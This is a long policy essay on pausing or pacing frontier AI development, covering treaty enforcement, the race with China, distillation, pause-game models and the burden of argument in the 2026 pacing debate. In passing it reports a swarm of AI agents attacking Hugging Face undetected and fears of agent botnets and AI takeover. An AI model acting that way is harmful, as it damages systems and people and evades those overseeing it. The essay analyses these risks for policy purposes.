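The enforcement system may be the hardest part of a long pause to reverse. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe a halt lasting "potentially decades" in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk,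 and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about 500,000 dollars in 2025, outside monitored buildings. Governments would also restrict research on better training methods and check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

People could keep using existing AI systems, and a small council could adjust the limits quickly. But the halt would last until superintelligence could be built safely, and the proposal doesn't specify a test for that. A public statement that Scher and colleagues cite requires "broad scientific consensus". If researchers keep disagreeing as widely as they do in surveys, that condition might never be met.

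Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would forgo useful AI and create "some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they think this risk would be lower than it is now. They reason that uncontrolled AI could itself give governments powerful tools for surveillance, propaganda and policing. They may be right, but they are comparing two forecasts and give no probability for either. The agreement's chip inspections would mostly burden companies and researchers, whereas AI surveillance could affect everyone in a country.

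The powers needed to enforce a pause would probably have to grow with time. As training methods improve, developers need less computing to reach a given level of capability, so inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips. In the extreme case Bostrom mentions, a superintelligence could run on ordinary consumer hardware. Stopping that might require monitoring a large part of the population. But a pause of a few months could rely on checking that the largest data centres were idle, and governments could dismantle those arrangements fairly easily afterwards. The danger that the powers become permanent is therefore mainly an argument against long pauses.

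### Being able to pause without pausing

Fist and Khan propose preparing to slow automated AI research, which would avoid having to choose now whether to slow it. They want the American government to start with "low-regret" steps, which would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated. In an open letter, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies similarly called on the government to support international work on the technical and legal tools for pacing AI development.

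Being able to pause later has option value. People keep the benefits of progress in the meantime and give up only what the preparation requires. Suppose that in the worked example preparation lowers the expected value by 1, and that a warning comes in time to stop a third of dangerous systems before they do damage. If there are no false alarms, carrying on while being ready to stop is worth about 61, compared with 45 for launching with no plan. Waiting a year is worth more than carrying on with this preparation only if tests during that year would catch at least 41 percent of dangerous systems.

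The strategy depends on that warning arriving in time, but Fist and Khan themselves say that if AI systems automated AI research, leaps in capability as large as the one that brought Claude Mythos's cybersecurity skills might come every week or even every day. Defenders would have little time to respond, particularly to threats such as engineered viruses, where attack may be easier than defence. Even a government with a pause ready would need to notice the danger, agree that it was real and act before the next leap. OpenAI's researchers did not notice the attack on Hugging Face at the time, and some systems might give no warning.

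If the chance of a timely warning in the example were only 2 percent, preparation would add nothing. The choice would again be between launching now and stopping in advance, and stopping would mean accepting the losses from a pause even if the system is safe. Preparation can speed up decisions, for example by settling in advance who may order a pause and what evidence would justify it, but it can't create missing evidence. The case for waiting to see is therefore strongest for people who expect gradual progress and visible failures.

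Scher and colleagues fear that the ability to pause AI development will disappear. Today a few companies make the specialised chips that frontier AI requires, so governments can still track the chips. Scher and colleagues expect tracking to become harder as the chips spread, more suppliers appear and AI speeds up its own development. Someone who thinks a pause is probably unnecessary could still want to preserve the ability to impose one.

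But some of the preparation would create the powers that opponents fear. A register of all large chip clusters, for example, would be useful for a pause, but also for a government that wanted to control who could use AI. Research into verifying what a chip is doing, or a draft treaty that nobody has signed, gives officials no new power over anyone. Those steps can come first with little risk, though starting with them would leave more to do if the danger appeared suddenly.

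## Whether slowing down hands the lead to China

A pause that would otherwise work well could still do harm if only one country observed it. In September 2026, President Trump gave this reason for refusing to slow down. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, he told reporters that the United States was "leading China on AI", that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins AI, wins". David Sacks, his former AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. In 2023, Andreessen had called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI.

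### The argument in four steps

1. The United States adopts a precaution that binds only American companies.
2. Chinese companies carry on at about the same speed.
3. They overtake the Americans.
4. A world in which China leads in AI is worse, or at least no safer, than one in which the United States never slowed down.

The argument works only if all four steps hold. The first fails if both countries observe a limit, so the argument is an objection only to acting alone. It has little force against measures that barely slow anyone, such as incident reports, and none against protecting American laboratories from theft, which would help preserve the lead.

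The fourth step is partly about politics. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because the Chinese Communist Party is the regime most able to use frontier AI to entrench authoritarian rule. That harm could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owners wanted. But if the main danger is losing control of AI, the danger exists no matter who builds it, and the fourth step holds only if a Chinese system would be more dangerous than an American one.

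Suppose an American-led AI carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and a pause would cut that to 6 percent but might let China take the lead. If a Chinese-led AI would also carry a 10 percent risk, the pause cannot make a catastrophe more likely. If a Chinese-led AI would carry a 15 percent risk, the pause raises the overall risk only if it is more than 44 percent likely to give China the lead. If a Chinese-led AI would carry a 40 percent risk, that threshold falls to 12 percent. Someone who counts Chinese dominance as a harm in itself would set a lower threshold in every case.

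A government that saw the danger would also have its own reason to slow down, which weakens the second step. If Beijing ignores the danger, an American lead protects people only if the Americans use it, for example to run longer safety tests. Officials who insist that every month counts can never use any of the lead for safety.

Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But Bauschard (2026) objects in *The Race to What?* that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He asks how having a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, it is not obvious that the United States would still control it.

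### How far behind China is

Most estimates put the best Chinese models between six and nine months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds an average lag of about seven months, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. 80,000 Hours gives six and a half months across dozens of tests. Dan Wang, writing in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, gives six to nine months.

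Epoch dates models by their public release. ChinaTalk argued in December 2026 that this understates the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. The newsletter's writer would add about two months to the lead, but that is a personal estimate.

Other measures give different impressions. On Arena, a website that ranks models by which answers people prefer, the best American model scored 1,503 in March 2026 and the best Chinese model 1,464, a gap that *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports as 2.7 percent. The percentage means little, because the zero point of such ratings is arbitrary. If Arena uses the usual rating formula, a 39-point gap means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time, which is close. But people choosing between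 two chat replies may not notice which model is better at research or hacking. When the American and British governments tested the Chinese model Kimi K3, they found its cyber abilities significantly below those of the newest American models.

### How much China learns from American models

The lag would be longer if Chinese companies could not learn from American ones. ChinaTalk compares the Chinese companies to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader and so meets less wind. Their best-known method is distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. They can also buy older training data for much less than American companies paid, copy methods that others have shown to work, and benefit from spying.

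ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. The figure builds on work by the Institute for Progress. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which past trends suggest should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute then estimated that distillation cuts that lead by about six and a half months.

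Both parts of this estimate are uncertain. The evidence on distillation is scarce, as ChinaTalk admits, and relies on cases such as experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The conversion from computing power to months is also rough. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage gives a lead of one to two years, so a sixteenfold advantage would give 14 to 29 months. Chinese engineers doing more with fewer chips could also explain part of the difference between the expected and the observed lead. ChinaTalk doubts this, since laboratories with more chips can run more experiments. But a shortage of chips is a strong reason to use them efficiently, and according to Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), Chinese policymakers have an incentive to increase efficiency and become self-reliant.

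If China gains half a year by following the Americans, slowing the Americans would slow China too. ChinaTalk considers a rule that would make American companies hold back new models for six more months of safety tests. Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the American lead might stay the same or even grow. But the rule would delay releases without slowing research, so it would do little about dangers that arise inside a laboratory.

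A limit on the computing power that companies can use for research would shrink the lead, but by less than people might expect, because each step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power used for the previous one. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so if it is worth 13 months, a company that gave up half its computing power would lose only about three months. Under Astral Codex Ten's conversion, the loss would be about four to seven months.

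Slowing the leader does much less to slow a follower in some circumstances:

- The follower may already have what it needs. A company that has stolen a model's files keeps them whatever the Americans do next.
- American companies may slow their internal research while they keep selling access to strong models, which leaves Chinese laboratories plenty to learn from.
- The follower may be making most of its progress through its own research, as it would once it had nearly caught up.
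- American companies may succeed in blocking distillation. China would then fall further behind, but its speed would no longer depend much on theirs.

American companies are trying to block distillation. Anthropic, which also campaigns for chip controls, accused the Chinese company MiniMax of distilling its models through about 13 million exchanges and Alibaba of doing so through 151 million. Both alleged efforts were largely aimed at programming. Chinese officials reject some such accusations, and China's embassy called those against Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, entirely unfounded. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects them to find ways round. Resellers in China already offer access to its models through foreign intermediaries, and a company that hides its model's reasoning still has to show customers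 the code the model writes.

### What the advantage in chips is worth

In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Avi Parrack (2026) argues that a few months' lead in research matters less than a lasting advantage in computing power, which he puts at about nine to one. He assumes that slowing down would be good for safety and asks only whether the United States could do so without losing its lead.

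More chips make research faster, though not in proportion, because researchers cannot split every problem into parts that run side by side. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese one, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of 3.5. If the two were equally capable, the American laboratory could therefore match the Chinese one's speed with less than a third of its own chips and use the rest for safety work and customers.

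The remaining chips would also run more AI workers. If China spent half its computing power on research and the United States matched that amount, Parrack calculates that the Americans would have about 17 times as much left for everything else (8.5 units against 0.5, from a starting ratio of nine to one). If four American companies each matched it, the ratio would be 14. He thinks a slower pace might lose little time, since accidents and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. Slowing down would also give companies time to protect their secrets, and a lead could vanish overnight if they don't.

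Other figures support a large American advantage, though not exactly nine to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of computing capacity at 77 percent and China's at 12, a ratio of about six to one. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investors' newsletter, reports Epoch AI's estimate that the United States received about 72 percent of the AI computing power supplied between 2022 and June 2026 and China less than 10. The American share rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. Wang puts the ratio at roughly seven to one. The sixteenfold figure is higher because it compares the leading laboratories rather than the two countries.

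National totals of computing power can mislead because American companies compete and do not share their chips. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), the longer version of the article, considers the possibility that China pools its computing power while the United States cannot. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes this as likely and predicts that China will build clusters of 100,000 or more chips to bring at least one of its laboratories close to American ones.

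The American advantage also depends on export controls. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* expects Chinese chipmakers to remain behind through 2027 and 2028, because the most advanced chips require machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. It also expects China to rely on some smuggled chips, so a lasting advantage depends on enforcing those controls. China could narrow the gap in other ways, and Heffernan's comparison finds it catching up fastest in models and in electricity for data centres.

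### How long one country can pause alone

Li Gan's earlier model dealt with pauses by a single laboratory. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a foreign rival that starts six months behind the leader and advances through its own research and through knowledge that spreads from the leader. This spread closes about a tenth of the gap each month, so it helps the rival much less as the gap narrows.

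If the leader stops, the follower therefore slows down as it approaches. With a constant speed of own research, it catches up after

months to catch up = ln(1 + u) / δ

where δ is the share of the gap that spreading knowledge closes each month, and u compares progress from the leader's knowledge with progress from the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. If u is 3.9, the follower needs twice as long as its original lag. If u is 1.4, it needs one and a half times as long, and if its own research does all the work, it needs only about as long as the lag.

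In Gan's main example the follower takes 12 months to catch up, so a lone pause could last a year. Scher and colleagues estimated in their treaty proposal that such a pause would gain around six months. But Gan took the 12 months from a judgment by the AI Futures Project, not from evidence, and used it to calculate that 81 percent of the follower's initial progress must come from the leader. ChinaTalk's estimate that following the Americans halves China's lag makes a large share plausible, but nobody has measured the share.

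A leader that slows down can stay ahead much longer than one that stops. At full speed, Gan's leader puts half of its computing power into making models more capable. It could cut that share to just under 1 percent and never lose its lead, because the follower's research is so slow. If it cut the share to half of 1 percent, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months.

Staying ahead does not guarantee safety. The table gives the probability that either country causes a catastrophe, again using Gan's assumption of a 75 percent risk at full speed. The outcome depends on whether the first country to finish the takeoff can stop the other's AI from causing a disaster.

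| Course of action | Winner ends the danger everywhere | Each country stays dangerous until it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80 percent | 99 percent |
| Leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29 percent | 94 percent |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7 percent | 79 percent |

If the winner ends the danger, a 12-month joint pause leaves a risk of 27 percent, only slightly below the 29 percent left by a lone pause of the same length. A joint pause is better mainly because it can last longer without either country being overtaken. If the winner cannot end the danger, a lone pause achieves very little, because the other country's unsafe systems remain. The race argument is strongest in this case, although racing achieves nothing.

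Some domestic rules make the world more dangerous in the model. One rule, which slows development whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling, lowers the risk posed by the leader's own systems from 75 to 65 percent but raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent when a rival is racing. It slows the leader near the end of the takeoff, when systems are most dangerous, and the rival catches up at that stage. Limits that spread the delay over the whole period do much better. The global risk falls to 41 percent if the leader devotes 5 percent of its computing power to capability research and 25 percent to safety.

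### How long a joint pause can last

Two countries that agree to pause would each be tempted to cheat. In Gan's example, a government scores 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If it advances in secret and the other never responds, it scores 3.2 and the country still pausing scores 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other side restarts and both score 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile on average once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 32 percent, since 0.32 × 1.0 plus 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. At that rate, a government that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

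Deterrence gets harder as the pause goes on. Companies keep buying chips, so a secret project that starts later can move faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years, even though neither side's models have improved. Inspectors then have less time to find the project, so they have to look harder, which costs more. In the example, inspection costs more than the agreement is worth to either government after about 19 months.

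This date depends heavily on the assumptions. Halving the burden of inspection would let the agreement last almost 32 months, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from ever starting. Adding a verified commitment to equal safety research extends the agreement to about 25 months. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement would fail from the start unless inspection were less burdensome. The scores are also invented. When Gan replaces the risks in the example with the much higher ones from his own takeoff model, the agreement works only between about months 6 and 10. At first, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would not really restart after catching a cheat, so its threat to do so would not deter cheating.

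In the model, limiting training is still not enough for a long pause if the stock of chips keeps growing. That growth is the only reason the window shrinks in the model, so an agreement that also limited the number of chips would keep it open longer. Chip limits would be expensive because the same chips are used to serve customers.

### Who would slow down, and by how much

Supporters of slowing down disagree about whether the United States can do enough alone. Amodei's September plan called for companies in democratic countries to coordinate first, and for governments then to seek an agreement with China to the extent they could verify it. He thinks a coordinated slowdown could allow more time for safety work without giving up the American lead. He rejects a complete stop, though he wrote in November that his company would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

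The AI Futures Project considers this far too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small will take many years and that the American lead is far shorter than that. The project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If negotiations failed and China were determined to race, the project would want the United States to resume research as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

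Lifland also estimates that Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a larger step in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Independent auditors would check how companies use their chips, with a 15 percent cap on the share used to make models more capable. In the paper's example, a company starts at 64 percent. Larsen and Dean estimate that the cap would delay the period of very rapid progress by a year, but they think this is probably still too little to prevent an AI takeover.

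The table compares these delays with a lead of six and a half months, on the pessimistic assumption that China does not slow down at all.

| Measure | Estimated American delay | What remains of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment | 2 to 4 weeks | About 6 months |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | 2 to 5 months | 1.5 to 4.5 months |
| Cap of 15 percent on capability research | About a year | None, with China 5 to 6 months ahead |
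| Slowdown of several years | Several years | None |

The race argument is therefore not a good reason to reject the waiting periods, even if its premises are accepted. It is a good reason to reject the cap only if China can keep up its speed without new American models to learn from, and it is strongest against a long American slowdown with no agreement. All the delay estimates come from members of one group and are very uncertain, so the 90-day period could shrink the lead by more than the table shows.

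A pause can also have much less effect than its length suggests. Anthropic has delayed a large training run by six weeks while continuing its other research, and Lifland estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

### Beijing's answer

China has not welcomed the American calls for restraint. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei, in his September essay, asked Washington to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling and the use of data centres abroad. He also wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI.

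Guo's remark leaves open whether China would accept limits that applied equally to both countries. Amodei's proposal was unequal, since China would have had to cooperate on safety while losing access to the chips it wants. He has a reason to keep the chip controls, because they help give the United States room to slow down, but they also make Chinese officials more likely to see any slowdown as a way of holding China back. Even so, the two governments have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised.

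China may also have different goals for AI than the United States. Brookings describes American AI as driven by private investment in ever larger models, and Chinese AI as driven by state planning and strongest in robots and other physical uses. If China is less interested in superintelligence, it has less reason to try to build it first, and perhaps less to lose by agreeing not to build it. But Chinese companies still produce general models that come close to the best, so the difference in strategy is only weakly reassuring.

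### Verifying a treaty

Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed treaty would give up the American lead. They add that an agreement between the United States and China alone would only buy time until the next closest country caught up, probably in a couple of years. The coalition would therefore offer members security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. It would also impose sanctions and visa bans and, as a last resort, disrupt a project that threatened to reach superintelligence.

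Governments could find large training runs fairly easily by tracing the chips through sales records and power use. Inspectors would then have to tell whether a chip was training a new model or running an existing one. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices inside the chips can do this, but the coalition would still have to develop them.

Research on better training methods, which the treaty would also restrict, is much harder to check. It needs fewer chips, and a good idea can fit in a few lines of code. DeepSeek's R1, released in 2025, used about four times as much computation as the treaty would allow for training. Scher and colleagues expect that models trained within the limit could become much more capable than today's models of that size.

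Inspectors inside a data centre might also learn trade secrets or see military work that governments want to hide, and Scher and colleagues list leaks among the drawbacks of their plan. Gan's model counts only the financial cost of inspection, so real governments may accept less inspection than his example assumes.

The United States and the Soviet Union had similar worries about nuclear inspections and still limited their long-range weapons by treaty, but they were counting missiles, which change slowly. The American officials who assessed the treaty's verification in 1989 asked whether they would detect cheating and whether they would have time to respond to it. For AI, that time is longest at the start of a pause. Gan suggests that an agreement could include an earlier restart date or inspections that get stricter over time. Governments could probably verify a pause of about a year even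 before they had worked out how to police research.

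## How the burden of argument changes

People who think AI poses no serious danger don't have to estimate how many deaths a pause would cause, or how many months it would take off the lead over China. If the danger is zero, any downside is enough to reject the pause. Once they admit some danger, they need those estimates, and supporters of the pause need some new ones too.

The burden of argument determines which side must supply evidence, and how much, before its policy should prevail. The table shows how this burden changes.

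| | The critic denies the risk | The critic admits some risk |
|---|---|---|
| What supporters of a measure must show | Catastrophe is a serious possibility | This measure lowers the risk by enough to make up for what it costs |
| What critics must show | There is good reason to doubt the danger | This measure, and not some stricter one, would delay or prevent particular benefits |
| Evidence that matters | How AI systems behave and how fast they improve | What similar rules have done, and what people would do with extra time |
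| Result if neither side has evidence | Critics win | It depends on how cheap and reversible the measure is |

Critics who accept the risk but argue that precaution costs more can no longer rely on doubt alone, but supporters of precaution also lose an advantage. While the dispute is about whether the danger exists, every new incident helps supporters. Once critics accept the danger, another break-in by AI agents is much weaker evidence for precaution, because it doesn't show that an audit would have prevented the break-in.

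Critics also have to show more if they admit more risk. Suppose a rule delays frontier AI by three months, and AI would otherwise avert a tenth of all deaths. The delay then leads to at most about 1.6 million additional deaths, and the rule prevents as many in expectation if it cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.02 percentage points. A critic who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can oppose the rule by arguing that it would remove less than a fifth of that risk. A critic who admits a 5 percent risk has to argue that it would remove less than about 1/270 of it, which is much harder to believe of a rule that has any effect.

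In a study of podcast interviews, Koçak and colleagues found some signs of an uneven burden of argument. Speakers gave slightly more supporting premises for pessimistic conclusions about AI than for optimistic ones, 5.85 against 5.47 on average, perhaps because pessimists felt they had more to prove. Speakers stated 95 percent of their forecasts openly but left about a third of their causal claims unstated. This omission is a problem once one side has admitted the risk, because the remaining dispute is mostly about what a given rule would cause.

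### Three rules of proof

Andreessen's 2023 demand for a testable hypothesis resembles the saying, made famous by the astronomer Carl Sagan, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The reasoning behind the saying is sound. If someone initially puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, even evidence that is 10,000 times more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't should raise their estimate only to about 1 percent.

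The two sides disagree about what to expect from AI by default, so they also disagree about which claims are extraordinary. Andreessen demands extraordinary evidence for the claim that AI could cause extinction, but not for the claim that it will prevent most common causes of death, which is at least as surprising. Conclusive proof that AI will cause extinction would come too late to use. Taking a precaution can also require less evidence than he demands, since people install smoke alarms without extraordinary evidence that their house will burn down.

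Price defends nearly the opposite rule, "big bang, low bar": the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He first worked on it with Matthew Connolly, after an editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many patients for possible heart attacks who turn out to be fine, because missing a real one is much worse. A criminal court does the reverse and lets some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse. Price likewise thinks those who want to set aside the risk from AI should have much more to prove than those who raise it.

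This rule seems right for deciding what to investigate, but it goes wrong when people use it to decide what to do. Emergency rooms can tolerate false alarms because an extra blood test does little harm and doctors don't perform heart surgery on every patient with chest pain.

Price's own benchmark shows the difficulty. He suggests that commercial aviation, with about one serious accident in ten million flights, gives a crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from an AI that threatens the species. Cutting the risk from one in a million to one in ten million before launch would save about 7,500 lives on average. That would justify a delay of about an hour if AI would end all deaths, or about ten hours if it would avert a tenth of them.

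A stricter rule would make developers prove that their systems are safe, as the Wingspread statement required of new technologies in general. Yampolskiy's distrust of industry supports such a rule. He doesn't trust companies to judge their own products, because tobacco companies assured the public for years that cigarettes were harmless and software companies make users sign away any claim to reliability. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who compares AI to a bridge. If some engineers put the bridge's chance of collapse at 2 to 20 percent and others put it above 90 percent, Soares argues, the authorities would close it at once.

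The bridge comparison captures the risk well but understates the harm of waiting, since drivers can usually take another road, while a patient waiting for a cure may have no alternative. The rule has a deeper problem in Yampolskiy's case. According to Koçak and colleagues, he thinks that guaranteeing permanent safety would mean writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. If he is right, no developer could ever pass the test, so the rule amounts to a permanent ban. He would do better to argue for the ban openly and account for the benefits people would lose.

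Andreessen's rule depends on how unlikely a claim seems, Price's rule on how bad the harm would be, and the developer's burden on who is building the system. None of them depends on what we would give up by taking the precaution, which is what a critic who admits the risk is arguing about. A more sensible standard would require little evidence for mandatory incident reports and a great deal for banning a technology for decades.

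In January 2026 Amodei similarly criticised people who "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them". Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* attacks the passage as a caricature of anyone more worried than Amodei. Mowshowitz may be right, but the standard is reasonable. Amodei also wants the search for evidence to be honest enough that it "could also turn up evidence of a lack of danger", as Lawfare quotes him. Critics of a rule should likewise say what evidence would show that it costs little.

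### Ways of avoiding the burden

Someone can reasonably deny the risk and also argue that precaution would cost too much, just as a lawyer may say that her client wasn't at the scene and that, if he was, he acted in self-defence. The most common evasion is to answer every question about the danger by talking about growth, and every question about growth by denying the danger. Some supporters of precaution do something similar. They say that AI will soon be powerful enough to kill everyone, and that we would lose little from a long pause because the promised cures are hype, but a system that capable could probably do a lot for medicine as well.

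Some critics cite the cost of a ban when the proposal is much milder. Andreessen's phrase "any deceleration" encourages this because it covers bans and milder measures alike. Supporters do the reverse when they cite the low cost of a disclosure law and then ask for a licensing agency.

Critics of precaution can also treat benefits as certain and risks as speculative, as when they blame a year's delay for all 62 million yearly deaths. Supporters make the opposite error when they dismiss every forecast of a cure but accept forecasts of catastrophe.

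Finally, either side can treat the stakes as infinite, so that no cost counts. In 1986 a NASA manager, told that it was too cold to launch the Challenger safely, asked the engineers whether they wanted him to wait until April. The engineers could say what would end the delay, because they objected only to launching in the cold. Supporters of an AI pause should also be able to say what would end it. If no evidence could, they are no longer weighing costs against risks. Opponents of a pause do this too. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, said that if China took the lead in AI, "nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. Taken literally, that would justify any risk.

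### The comparison with climate policy

People who want to slow AI sometimes compare their opponents to those who resist action on climate change. Yampolskiy compares the opponents' position to climate change denial. The cost argument is closer to the ones in *Discourses of Climate Delay*, a 2020 paper by William Lamb and colleagues. The paper lists twelve arguments for doing little about climate change while accepting that it is real, and sorts them into four groups: someone else should act first, mild measures are enough, action would do too much harm, and success is impossible.

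All four have counterparts in the AI debate, where people argue that China should stop first, that defensive AI will protect us, that delay will kill patients, and that nobody can stop people from writing code. The catalogue helps readers anticipate such arguments. It also shows that when people admit a problem, what they say about it often changes much more than what they want to do.

But putting an argument in a category does not refute it. A country that cuts its emissions alone does bear a cost that others escape, and the same could be true of a country that slows AI alone. Lamb and colleagues accept that many of the arguments begin from legitimate concerns, but they object to using those concerns to mislead or to make action seem hopeless.

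Anyone who uses the word "delay" also assumes that the action is right and only its timing is in dispute. That is a reasonable assumption for climate change, because scientists have long temperature records and can estimate how much warming a tonne of carbon dioxide causes, but nobody can say how much risk an audit of an AI company removes. Yampolskiy points out that climate change is at least gradual, whereas a sudden leap to superintelligence would be like the planet warming by 100 degrees in a week. If he is right about the speed, delay is far more dangerous for AI than for the climate, but critics dispute that forecast.

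### The dispute over pacing

The argument over "pacing" in the second half of 2026 was the first large public test of the new burden, because many of the people asking for precaution were building the technology. In July, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 people eventually signed. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the tools for a joint slowdown don't exist. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

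The letter's request is modest, so it needs only modest evidence. According to Mowshowitz, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress noted that the letter contained no conclusive evidence of the danger and no list of interventions. Those omissions would seriously weaken a case for a moratorium, but they matter little in a case for research into verification. The signatures are weak evidence about the danger. By one count in late July, about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's, and nobody knows what the others thought.

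Mowshowitz complains that many opponents ignored the difference between preparing to slow down and slowing down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed the letter anyway because he would rather have a plan than a panicked reaction to a crisis. So critics who oppose the letter on grounds of cost have to show that the tools for slowing down would themselves do harm, for example by giving governments new powers over computing. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who also signed, worried about this and hoped that the tools would not become excessive.

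Amodei asked for more in September, so he had more to prove. He wanted companies to slow down immediately because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

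The botnet alone would not justify a long slowdown. If a life is valued at $10 million, $300 billion of damage is equivalent to 30,000 deaths. But a two-year delay to frontier AI would result in about 12 million more deaths if AI would otherwise avert a tenth of all deaths. Amodei's case depends on the larger harms he expects to follow.

Amodei believes that an extra year or two of work on current models could "greatly reduce" the risk, though he doesn't give a number. On the same assumptions, a two-year delay breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.15 percentage points, so halving a 1 percent risk would be more than enough. If AI would end all deaths, the delay would have to lower the risk by 1.5 points, which means halving a 3 percent risk. Amodei could therefore meet the burden without assuming a very high danger, provided that the research works about as well as he expects.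 He is also proposing less than a full stop, which should delay AI's benefits less. He acknowledges the harm of delay, and mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

Venkatesh Rao is even more optimistic. The tagline of *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) is "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". If that were true, pacing would speed up AI development overall, and its supporters would have an easy case. But they would need to show that accidents delay the industry by more than the precautions do.

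President Trump mostly went back to denial. He called the fear of AI a hoax and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. NDTV's *Trump, Suprisingly, Is Right This Time About Both China And AI* reports that he was worried about losing to China, which he thought was only a year behind, and not about AI killing humanity. He estimated the lead, but to meet the burden of argument he would also have to show how much of it a particular rule would use up. The November waiting periods, for example, would probably use up a few months. Trump's government did not treat the whole subject as a hoax. Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to his own plan for outside evaluators.

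Trump's question about bankruptcy concerns motive, and so do several other replies. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists a suspicion that Amodei's essay was marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. The New Indian Express answers Trump by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually end up controlling their own regulation, so their leaders may have good reason to ask for it. Like Andreessen's remarks about bootleggers, these suspicions are a reason to write the rules carefully, but they don't show what people would lose from a delay.

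Critics who admit the risk have made better arguments. NDTV's *The AI Revolution* accepts that the possibility of losing control "justifies serious safeguards", then objects that a country that slows down alone could fall behind militarily. This is a proper cost argument that identifies who would lose what. But, like the race argument in general, it applies mainly to halting alone, which neither Amodei nor the employees had proposed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also thought pacing was "in everyone's interest".

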